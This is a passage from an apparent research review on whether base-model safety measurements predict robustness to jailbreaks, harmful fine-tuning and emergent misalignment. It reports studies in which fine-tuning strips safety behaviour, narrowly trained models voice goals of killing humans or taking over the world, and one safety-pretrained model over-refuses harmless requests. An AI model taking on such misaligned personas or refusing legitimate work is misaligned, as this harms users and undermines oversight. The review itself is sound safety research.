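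This fits acquisition better than return, although it concerns training that starts from the base model rather than training that removes safety. OLMo 3 is also only one base model, so we can't tell from it whether a base model with a 10% unsafe rate would have led to safer versions under the same training.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes several base models with different dispositions and compares each with its own attacked assistant on the same questions. Such an experiment would give identical post-training to base models that clearly differ on the metric. Ideally, the resulting assistants would behave alike before the attack, so any differences between them afterwards couldn't have been there already. The models in *Safety Pretraining* come close, because safety training nearly closed the large gap between them.

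The researchers would then give every assistant the same further training, with one copy trained on harmless data it had not seen before and another on harmful examples. They would also train each untouched base model on the harmful examples, to measure what those examples teach a model that has had no safety training.

For model i, let B_i be the rate of bad behaviour in the base model, P_i the rate after post-training, and A_i the rate after the further training. The fraction of the way back is

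F_i = (A_i − P_i) / (B_i − P_i).

A value of 0 means the post-trained behaviour persisted, and 1 means the average rate returned to the base level. A value well above 1 suggests the new data had an effect of its own. For example, if the rate for the misalignment-added model from Tice and colleagues rose from 20.9% to 35.9%, F would be about 0.5. For their alignment-added model, F would be meaningless because B and P differ by only 0.1 points.

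An average can match by coincidence. Harmful data might push a model to 50% when its base rate also happened to be 50%, even though the two versions failed on different questions. The researchers should therefore compare the scores question by question. If a_i and b_i are the lists of scores for attacked model i and its base model, and r is the correlation between two lists, the quantity of interest is

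r(a_i, b_i) − average over j ≠ i of r(a_i, b_j).

The measure is the attacked model's correlation with its own base model, minus its average correlation with the other base models. The subtraction is necessary because some questions are harder for every model. A correlation of 0.6 with its own base model would mean little if the average with the others was also 0.6, but if that average was 0.3, the attacked model would seem to have inherited something specific to its own base model. Scoring each base model twice would show how high the correlation could go, given the noise in the test.

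A developer choosing a base model would mainly want to know whether models with higher B also end up with higher A, so this correlation can't replace a comparison of the overall rates.

Researchers should ask the same questions at every stage, in both plain text and chat. Tice and colleagues questioned the base models in plain text and the assistants in chat, which makes sense for measuring each in its natural setting. But safety training may work less well outside the chat format, so an assistant that seems to behave like its base model in plain text after the attack might have done so before it too.

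The models that Tice and colleagues released could be used for a first test. On the article questions, their misalignment-added model did worse than the filtered one before post-training and better after it. If return is right, the two should swap places again when the post-training is removed. If persistence is right, they should keep their present order, and if acquisition is right, both should move towards whatever the new data teach. Two models, each trained only once, couldn't settle the question, but the researchers released others too, and the most expensive part of the experiment, pretraining, is already done.

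## Do base-model measurements predict resistance to jailbreaks and to further fine-tuning?

A base-model score could help a developer choose a robust model as long as it correctly ranks the resulting assistants by robustness, even if it remains unclear whether base dispositions return after an attack. The best evidence comes from researchers who change the pretraining data and then test each model as a base model, after post-training, and after a jailbreak or further fine-tuning.

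In these studies, a completion test on the base model predicted which of two very different models would keep refusing after harmless fine-tuning. It was less reliable for jailbreaks and for choosing among similar models. Tests of dangerous knowledge look more promising, since a jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned.

### A gap that post-training hid

Post-training nearly closed the gap between the two models in *Safety Pretraining* that had scored 44% and 11% on the completion test. The researchers then fine-tuned both assistants on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and repeated the same harmful requests. The attack success rate nearly quadrupled for the ordinarily pretrained model but rose only slightly for the safety-pretrained one. The base-model scores had indicated this difference, whereas the scores after post-training were almost equal.

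This fits the idea that safety training mostly changes how replies begin. But with only two models, a metric with no predictive value would still rank them correctly half the time. The researchers also trained more models to find out which kinds of safety data mattered, and tested them after the mathematics fine-tuning. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

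| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context and warnings | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the assistant less robust. The researchers suggest that a model that has never read such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They got the rate down to about 8% by also inserting a tag into harmful passages throughout pretraining, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only during post-training.

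These models would make a good test of a base-model metric, because their outcomes are well spread out. But the paper gives completion scores only for the ordinary and the fully safety-pretrained models, so we can't compute a rank correlation across the table. Running the completion test on the models in between would have taken very little compute compared with training them.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, it started at about 10%, which is low but not close to zero. Post-training may therefore have hidden less of the original gap than the paper's description suggests.

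### Four starting points for the same safety data

Sam and colleagues varied when this kind of safety data entered pretraining. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data began, each model trained only on text rated safe.

The researchers tested the models in four conditions: as base models, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, and under an optimised jailbreak. For the jailbreak, a program searched for extra text that would make each model comply.

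They also generated replies in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the few most likely ones. SafeBeam keeps several candidate replies at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the harmful-text tag next. The table shows which models were safest, with each model named by when its safety data began.

| Stage | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
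| Base model | 20% and 60% (never was the least safe) | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% and 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak | No clear difference | 20% and 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base test predicted safety reasonably well until the models were jailbroken. A developer who followed it would have picked the 20% or the 60% model, and both were also among the safest after instruction tuning. The result after mathematics fine-tuning is less clear, because the paper lists the safest as the 20% model in the results, the 0% and 20% models beside the plot, and the 20% and 60% models in the summary of findings.

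The differences between those three models are therefore probably small. The base score may have been more useful for rejecting the model trained without safety data than for choosing among the rest. *Safety Pretraining* gives some support for this, since its model trained only on the safest text had the highest rate in the table after the same mathematics fine-tuning.

With SafeBeam, the 0% model ranked first on the base test and stayed safest through both rounds of fine-tuning. But the 20% and 60% models were significantly more robust to the optimised jailbreak, so a developer worried about determined attackers would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the base test.

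The 0% model had an advantage at the earlier stages because SafeBeam works only if the model has learned to connect the tag with harmful text, and this model had all of pretraining to learn that connection. The jailbreak result is harder to explain. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply when it already has a good grasp of language and the world, but they haven't tested this.

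Base scores from ordinary sampling predicted which two of the four models would best resist the jailbreak under SafeBeam, but base scores from SafeBeam itself did not. This may well be luck, since a random choice of two models would be right one time in six.

When the jailbroken models used ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference, so there was hardly any ranking of the models for a base-model metric to predict. The attack may have been strong enough to overwhelm every model equally. Using a weaker attack, or measuring how much effort the attack needed, might have revealed differences.

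Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using each model's internal activations. The classifiers worked best on the models that had received safety data earliest, especially when the data included the tags. A metric based on them would have ranked the 0% model highest, as SafeBeam did at the first three stages, but ordinary sampling on the base models did not. A model can evidently represent the difference between safe and harmful text very clearly without acting on it more reliably.

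The experiment is confounded because models that start on safety data earlier also read more of it. The researchers argue that timing must matter too, since more safety data did not consistently make models safer. Ordinary sampling supports this argument, because the 0% model read the most safety data but wasn't the safest base model. In the first three SafeBeam results, however, the model that read the most safety data was also the safest, so the argument fails there. The error bars reflect repeated sampling from each model, not repeated pretraining, so some of the differences could also disappear if someone trained the four models again.

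### Equally safe until someone fine-tunes them

*Can Native Safety Travel?* tests whether a model can gain the robustness that safety pretraining provides without repeating that pretraining. The researchers used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher was SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining*, and the student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design.

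In their main method, the student writes its own replies to safety-related prompts. At each token, the teacher sees the same text and supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The quantity to reduce is

0.7 × Σ_k D_KL(student || teacher) at k + 0.3 × (ordinary instruction-tuning loss),

where the sum runs over the positions in the student's reply, and the second term preserves the student's general abilities. Because the student writes the replies, the teacher can correct mistakes that the student actually makes. In a second version, the student learned from replies that the teacher had written. A third went back to the student's own replies but used a teacher whose safety came only from post-training.

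The table shows average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, post-trained | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on its own replies | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM on SafeLM's replies | 0.31% | 15.47% |
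| SmolLM2, distilled from a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

The two students distilled from SafeLM were 0.15 percentage points apart before the fine-tuning and more than 10 points apart after it. An evaluator who tested only default behaviour would have considered them interchangeable. Across the four versions of SmolLM2, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4.

Other models in the study show the same problem. Two versions of a model that handles both images and text, one distilled with the researchers' method and one given ordinary safety training, both complied with none of the harmful requests at first. After fine-tuning on science questions, the distilled version complied with 9% and the ordinary one with 33%. With Llama 3.2 3B as the student, the distilled model was slightly less safe than the ordinary one at first (1.7% against 0.6%) but safer at the end (11.6%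 against 18.7%).

These results are a reason to be cautious about using default behaviour as a predictor, but they also show a limit of base-model metrics. The four versions of SmolLM2 share one base score, so the spread between them, from 5% to 16%, comes entirely from later training. A developer who rejected SmolLM2 because of a poor base score would have missed the chance to make it much more robust.

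One measurement in the study suggests a way around this. The researchers had the original SmolLM2 continue the harmful openings from the completion test in *Safety Pretraining*, then measured how much probability the other versions gave to each harmful word it wrote. Distillation on the student's own replies reduced these probabilities sharply, almost as much as in SafeLM. Learning from SafeLM's replies reduced them much less, and ordinary safety post-training had little effect.

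A completion-style test seems to have separated the robust student from the fragile ones before any fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, because the published comparison covers only five words, which the researchers chose because both SafeLM and the robust student strongly suppressed them. A fair test would use every harmful word. Still, this kind of test may be worth repeating after each stage of training, since an assistant can change in ways that its ordinary refusals don't show.

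### Robust, or just unhelpful?

A model can also look robust because it is weak or refuses too much, which is a concern with SafeLM. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, a broad four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. SmolLM2 scored 49.6% after ordinary safety post-training.

The difference in robustness may not come from the safety data, because SafeLM and SmolLM2 also differ in general ability. *Safety Pretraining* includes a fairer comparison, between a model trained on ordinary web text and one given the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and educational material. These two scored about the same on MMLU (27.4% and 28.8%). The distilled student also eases the concern, because it kept the general ability of the ordinary SmolLM2 and was still much more robust.

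Researchers disagree about how often SafeLM refuses harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* reports no overall loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which studies another way of adding safety to pretraining, found severe over-refusal in SafeLM. SafeLM also followed only about 13% of the instructions on a standard test, despite training on six times as many tokens as the models it was compared with.

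If SafeLM is robust partly because it over-refuses, its good base score predicted something less valuable than it seemed to. Testing harmless requests at the same stages would show how much of the robustness comes from recognising harm. Sam and colleagues did this and found that, with ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. This kind of data therefore does not inevitably cause over-refusal.

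### Facts that a model never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied an outcome that depends more on knowledge than on willingness. The researchers removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone cause serious harm, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Another version used a second classifier to return some of the harmless documents to midtraining.

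The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful subjects.

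Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on a multiple-choice biology test, and filtering did slightly better when the models couldn't see the options. A low score on a finished model can therefore mean either that the knowledge is missing or that something is suppressing it, and only tampering makes the difference obvious.

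An advantage of testing the base model is that a low score is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, if nobody has yet trained it to withhold or scramble anything. Knowledge hidden by such training may quickly return, as it did in Che and colleagues' unlearning experiment.

The reason that a knowledge test might predict the result of an attack is fairly simple. Let C be the chance that a model complies with a harmful request, and K the chance that its answer is correct if it does. The chance of useful harmful help is then

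C × K.

Suppose model A complies with 1% of harmful requests and would be right 70% of the time, while model B complies with 5% and would be right 20% of the time. In ordinary use, A gives useful help with 0.7% of harmful requests and B with 1%, so A looks slightly safer. If an attack raises both compliance rates to 95%, the figures become 66.5% for A and 19% for B. The more an attack raises compliance, the more the outcome depends on K, which a disposition test doesn't measure.

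An attacker can still raise K by teaching the model what it lacks, but that requires good data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology and related datasets behind this kind of test cost over $200,000 to produce. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so their results show only that the attack becomes harder.

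A base-model knowledge test has several other limits as a predictor:

- A model can use facts that someone gives it. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An assistant that can search the web may therefore know much more in practice than its base score suggests. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.
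- Multiple-choice tests can be easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.
- The experiment didn't include instruction tuning. It shows that a lack of knowledge in a base model can survive attacks on that base model, but not that it survives a full post-training, which might teach some of the missing facts.

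The results in *Can Native Safety Travel?* help a little with the last point. The paper used a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher and Zephyr-7B, a chat model that already had the biology knowledge, as the student. It compared the distilled student with a version of Zephyr that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the unlearned version's score on the biology test from 28.1% to 36.3%, while the distilled version, which had started higher, rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The teacher, which had never read most of the relevant text, rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%.

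### Why removing bad examples doesn't work as well for dispositions

Filtering made models more robust in *Deep Ignorance*, but training on only the safest text made them less robust in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Complying with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact, and a model can learn to do it from almost any training data.

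Among the released models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of compliance could still jailbreak them. So a lower rate of harmful completions in the base model may not predict much about how well the assistant resists being deliberately trained to comply.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* provides contrary evidence, at least for SafeLM. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. SafeLM complied with 23% of these questions when 20% of the data was unsafe, and with 41% when 40% was unsafe. At both levels, it remained substantially safer than either version of SmolLM2.

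The SmolLM2 distilled on its own replies had a smaller advantage over the ordinary SmolLM2, and it lost that advantage as the share of unsafe data grew. With no unsafe data, the self-distilled model complied with 21% of the questions and the ordinary one with 38%. With 10% unsafe data, the figures were 51% and 57%, and from 20% upwards the two models differed little.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different attacks and different comparison models, and SafeLM's training included much more than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is still a hypothesis, because the knowledge and propensity experiments also differ in model size and training data. The most direct test would be to filter both kinds of text from the same pretraining data, then compare how quickly the same models regain the knowledge and the willingness to comply.

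For now, it makes sense to match the base-model test to the attack. Some evidence suggests that a completion test predicts refusals after harmless or mildly harmful fine-tuning. When the attack removes nearly all refusals, a knowledge test is more likely to predict how dangerous the resulting model will be. None of these experiments measured deception or power-seeking.

### A forecast that uses the fine-tuning data

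The examples so far mostly hold the later data fixed and compare models. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to forecast, before any fine-tuning, how particular datasets would change a given model.

Their method first passes each training example x_i through the untouched model and records the internal activations at the example's last token. Averaging these over all n examples gives one vector for each layer l:

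h(l) = (1/n) Σ_i h_i(l).

The researchers then give the model test questions and add this vector, scaled by a strength α, to its activations, so that a(l) becomes a(l) + α · h(l). Their forecast is the share of unsafe replies the model then gives. The process changes no weights, and in their timings it took about a tenth to a quarter as long as fine-tuning.

They tested safety forecasts on Qwen3-14B with four datasets. The model gave unsafe replies to 40.75% of the test requests before any fine-tuning.

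| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure computer code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure computer code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly forecast that all four datasets would make the model less safe, which isn't obvious from reading harmless instructions. It was much worse at predicting the size of the change. For the instructions without safety topics, it forecast a rise of more than 11 points, but the real rise was about four, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

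Across the four datasets, the forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. The method also ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, when the opposite was true. It ordered the datasets correctly within each pair, but the rank correlation across all four was −0.6.

The choice of α is part of the problem. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and reported what they considered the best result. For the two instruction datasets, α = 2 gave the forecasts in the table, while α = 1 would have given 43.25% and 46.90%, both within about two points of the observed rates. At α = 3, the model mostly stopped producing coherent text, so its unsafe rate fell to around 1%. A usable forecast would need a way to set α before the actual unsafe rate is known.

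The method can also predict a change in the wrong direction. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on harmless-looking data meant to make it favour New York City. They forecast that it would name the city 83% of the time when asked for its favourite place, up from 76%, but after fine-tuning it did so 3% of the time.

Despite these problems, the experiment shows why a score taken on the base model alone can't fully predict the effect of further fine-tuning. The same model ended up at between 41.85% and 47.85% depending on the fine-tuning data, but a score taken beforehand would be the same in all four cases. The models in this study had also already been post-trained, so we don't know whether the method works from a true base model.

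We can separate the two influences by writing the unsafe rate of model i after fine-tuning on dataset j as

Y_ij = average + model effect_i + data effect_j + interaction_ij.

A base-model metric can predict the model effect but not the data effect. This does no harm when a developer is choosing between models, because the data effect moves all of them by the same amount. The main difficulty is the interaction between model and data. If one model stays safe after fine-tuning on mathematics data but not on customer-service data, and another does the opposite, then neither is more robust in general and the right choice depends on the customer's data.

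In Bach and colleagues' experiment with harmless instructions, the choice of examples changed each model's attack success rate by at least 10 points, while the two models were never more than about three points apart with the same type of examples. Qwen was less safe with every selection, so the interaction between model and examples didn't change the models' order, but two models and three selections from one dataset are too few to show that it usually won't.

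A company that runs a fine-tuning service sees each customer's data and could combine a base-model score with a forecast of that dataset's effect. A developer releasing weights doesn't know what data people will use, so a base-model metric can at most help it identify models whose safe behaviour better survives fine-tuning across many plausible datasets. Researchers can check whether a metric does this only by fine-tuning every model on each dataset.

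## Do base-model measurements predict misalignment after narrow fine-tuning?

So far, base-model measurements don't seem to predict misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. In the most direct experiment, four base models had very different alignment scores, but the assistants made from them all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and none of the pretraining conditions gave consistent protection. The experiment was small, and there is some evidence that pretraining affects how far misalignment spreads, but current base-model metrics may be measuring the wrong thing.

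Even so, there is a reason to measure the base model. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can't have learned its answers about ruling the world from that data, so they probably come from pretraining.

### What narrow fine-tuning does to a model

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model then answered questions unrelated to code by expressing a willingness to kill humans and goals such as taking over the world. A version trained on secure code didn't do this, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it.

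The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the insecure-code version scored 32 points lower than the secure-code version when asked for its wish, but two points lower when a user complained about her husband.

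The *Nature* paper also examined a pretrained model, which had no safety training to lose. Zhang and colleagues report that emergent misalignment seemed to arise there too. If so, neither the loss of safety training nor a rebound to the base model's usual behaviour can be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) supports this. It reports emergent misalignment in models without safety training. When reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers, it found a stronger effect in a version of the o3-mini reasoning model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

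These results make it more plausible that a test could detect susceptibility before post-training. They also make a control more important, because base models give some harmful answers even without narrow fine-tuning. A researcher who narrowly fine-tunes a base model on flawed data has to show that it becomes worse than the same model fine-tuned on similar data without the flaw.

### A persona learned in pretraining

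OpenAI attributes emergent misalignment to personas, the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Narrow training on bad answers strengthens a misaligned persona, which then affects replies on other subjects.

To look for such a persona, its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler parts. It approximates an activation vector a as

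a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. For any one piece of text, nearly all the f values are zero, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the base model underlying GPT-4o because they expected the important features to have formed during pretraining. They used it to examine versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on incorrect information in one area, such as car maintenance. One feature became notably more active after training on incorrect information than on correct information. In the pretraining data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain.

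Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned, though sometimes incoherent, replies. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment. The reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code but smaller for one trained on bad legal information, so other features probably matter too.

Training the insecure-code model on a further 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to 0%. This quick recovery is consistent with fine-tuning having switched the model between personas it had already learned. However, it is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a few examples can also teach a simple new behaviour.

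If the account is right, misalignment after narrow fine-tuning should depend on how well the base model has learned to portray bad characters and how strongly the narrow data activate them. The usual two-choice test instead measures how often a model predicts that an AI will misbehave. A base model could predict that every AI will behave perfectly and still be very good at imitating human villains.

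The account may also leave little for a metric to predict. Almost any large training set of web text contains many descriptions of villains, so base models may hardly differ in this respect. OpenAI studied the feature in GPT-4o and did not compare base models in which it was stronger or weaker.

### Four base models and three kinds of bad advice

Tice and colleagues tested whether their pretraining changes protected against emergent misalignment. They used their four main models, whose rates of misaligned choices on the article questions had ranged from 9% to 51% before post-training and from 9% to 34% after.

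The researchers fine-tuned each assistant separately on three datasets of harmful but plausible advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They then asked the fine-tuned models the questions from the original study, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense.

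All 12 combinations of model and dataset produced emergent misalignment. The rates differed between models, but no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others.

For default behaviour, the alignment-added model ranked first on both sets of questions. If it had kept that advantage, it should also have ranked first on all three advice datasets, which would happen only one time in 64 if the order were random each time. It didn't, which is fairly good evidence that a low base score doesn't give strong protection. With only four models, we can conclude much less about whether there is a weaker relationship.

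The persona account may explain why the base scores didn't help. The filter removed text about AI and hostile non-human minds but left in ordinary human wrongdoing, so all four models had probably learned the kind of persona that OpenAI found. The published examples of misaligned answers fit this explanation, since a human villain could have given them. After training on risky financial advice, the alignment-added model recommended "absolute censorship", and the unfiltered model, trained on sports advice, suggested car theft and selling drugs.

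Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the same kind of persona feature in all four base models. If the feature was about equally strong in each, that would explain why the AI-related documents gave no protection.

The experiment used so few questions that one or two could greatly change a model's rate, as the GPT-4o replication shows. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

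A bigger problem is probably that the base score comes from choosing between two options, while the outcome comes from answers the model writes freely. In the midtraining experiment by Korbak and colleagues, two-choice scores didn't predict how the models ranked in chat, even without narrow fine-tuning. The metric might therefore have failed here because the format changed.

Tice and colleagues gave their two-choice questions to the narrowly fine-tuned models, and all of them made misaligned choices substantially more often. They used this result to check that the questions detect misalignment, not to compare the pretraining conditions. Comparing how the models rank on these questions before and after narrow fine-tuning would show whether the format was responsible.

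### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between pretrained and narrowly fine-tuned models, which looks more encouraging, but it compares questions within a model. Comparing averages can also mislead, as their scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show. The table gives harmlessness scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code |
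|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Views on gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Ways to make money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| The model's wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| "I feel bored" | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Average of all 24 prompts | 91.2 | 99.7 | 92.9 |

The pretrained and narrowly fine-tuned models did badly on different prompts, although their average scores are less than two points apart. The pretrained model gave its most harmful replies to the complaint about a husband, which the fine-tuned model handled fairly well. Across all 24 prompts (eight questions in three formats each), the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.1, so training on insecure code doesn't seem to have simply returned the model to its pretrained state.

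That is lower than usual for this set of prompts, where the correlation averaged 0.28 over 16 combinations of model, training data and settings. With so few prompts, none of the 16 correlations was significant at the 1% level. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the average was 0.30 and the correlation was significant for six of seven combinations, so the two versions' scores do seem to be somewhat related.

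Even a reliable correlation of 0.3 might have nothing to do with the particular base model. Suppose that a question's score is q + u in the pretrained model and q + w in the fine-tuned one. Here q is how safely models in general tend to answer that question, while u and w are unrelated variations with the same variance. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

r = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

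If differences between questions account for 30% of the variance, r would be 0.3 even if nothing specific to this base model carried over. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned model with a pretrained model from another family, which would help to test whether anything specific did carry over.

Their comparisons also used only two assistants, both 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen 2.5 family. A study of which base model is safest would need many more.

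Zhang and colleagues made better predictions from the models' internal activations. They recorded each test question's activation before narrow fine-tuning and measured how strongly it pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then trained a statistical model on these measurements to predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of that training, the predictions explained 27% to 48% of the variation in scores using the pretrained model's activations, and 22% to 52% using the instruction-tuned model's.

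The pretrained activations were about as useful as the later ones, but the prediction errors were still large. For one model trained on financial advice, the typical error on general questions was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 points for always guessing the average.

However, someone has to fine-tune the model and score its answers before fitting the statistical model. The method could help an evaluator estimate how a fine-tuned model would answer untested questions. But it can't forecast how a new base model will behave, and its predictions may mainly reflect which subjects tend to produce harmful answers. The pattern of scores also changed with the narrow dataset, so the starting model alone can't determine the outcome.

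### Model size, starting alignment and length of training

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training separate copies on insecure and secure code. They tested the copies with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Base models and assistants can both complete these, so the format doesn't have to change as it did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. To measure the effect of the insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the insecure copy's average score from the secure copy's.

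Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect in both training runs. Three more did so in only one run, so a single run can easily misclassify a model.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made all 12 open models misaligned. Bad medical advice is closer in subject than insecure code to questions about harming people, so some of its effect may be less surprising. A model's apparent susceptibility therefore depends on the narrow data, and a metric validated on one kind of data may not work for another.

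Larger models were more affected, with a correlation between size and the effect of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code result depends heavily on models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest effects, or differences between model families, could explain the correlation. The EMERGE benchmark showed no clear relation with model size.

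If size does matter, a validation study has to control for it. Suppose that a base-model metric X has a correlation of 0.47 with emergent misalignment Y, and a correlation of 0.70 with size S. The correlation that remains after accounting for size is

r(X,Y given S) = [r(X,Y) − r(X,S) · r(Y,S)] / √[(1 − r(X,S)²)(1 − r(Y,S)²)].

With a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, the numerator is 0.47 − 0.70 × 0.67, or about 0.001. The metric would have looked moderately useful but added almost no predictive information beyond the parameter count, which the developer already knows.

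Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether a model's alignment score before narrow fine-tuning predicted how far the score would fall. Models that started with better scores fell further during training on insecure code (r = −0.60). This doesn't establish that a good starting score is a warning sign, because the correlation could arise simply from measuring each fall from the starting score. If three models start at 9, 7 and 6 and all end at 5, their starting scores perfectly predict how far they fall but are unrelated to where they end up.

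Starting alignment did not predict the difference between the insecure and secure copies (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). The researchers recognise that the models whose alignment fell furthest may have been more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. This is another case where an alignment score taken before fine-tuning failed to predict emergent misalignment, though it isn't quite a test of a base-model metric because most of the models were already assistants.

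Models could also rank differently on emergent misalignment a fifth of the way through fine-tuning than at the end. At that point, DeepSeek-V3.1 had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task but hadn't yet shown emergent misalignment. The effect then grew sharply in the run described in detail. In other models, it appeared only near the end.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found more misalignment in models that fitted the narrow data more closely. For one model fine-tuned on financial advice with various training schedules, the correlation between training loss and alignment on the harmful-subject questions was 0.84. A base model could therefore appear resistant to misalignment only because it learns the narrow data more slowly. To rule this out, evaluators need to compare models that have learned the narrow task equally well, not only models that have had the same amount of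 training.

### Changing the share of misaligned pretraining data

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) directly varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining. They used an artificial language, which let them train small models from scratch and control all the training data.

Each prompt in this language is a sequence of "steps", which stand for ideas. Each step can appear as several different strings of tokens, just as people can express an idea in different words. A domain is like a subject, such as medicine, and determines which steps can appear and which steps can follow each one. A task determines which steps belong in the answer. Every task has two valid answers. In one task, the answer is either the last step or the first.

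The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained models on a mixture of both, trained them to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned them on the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. They measured the increase in misaligned answers in other domains.

On the easiest task, this increase was between 15% and 18% whether misaligned answers made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. On the hardest task, it roughly doubled over the same range, from about 7% to 15%. The spread to other domains rose from 20% to 37% of the increase in the fine-tuning domain. These figures imply that the increase in the fine-tuning domain changed much less, from about 35% to 41%, so pretraining mainly affected how far the misaligned answers spread.

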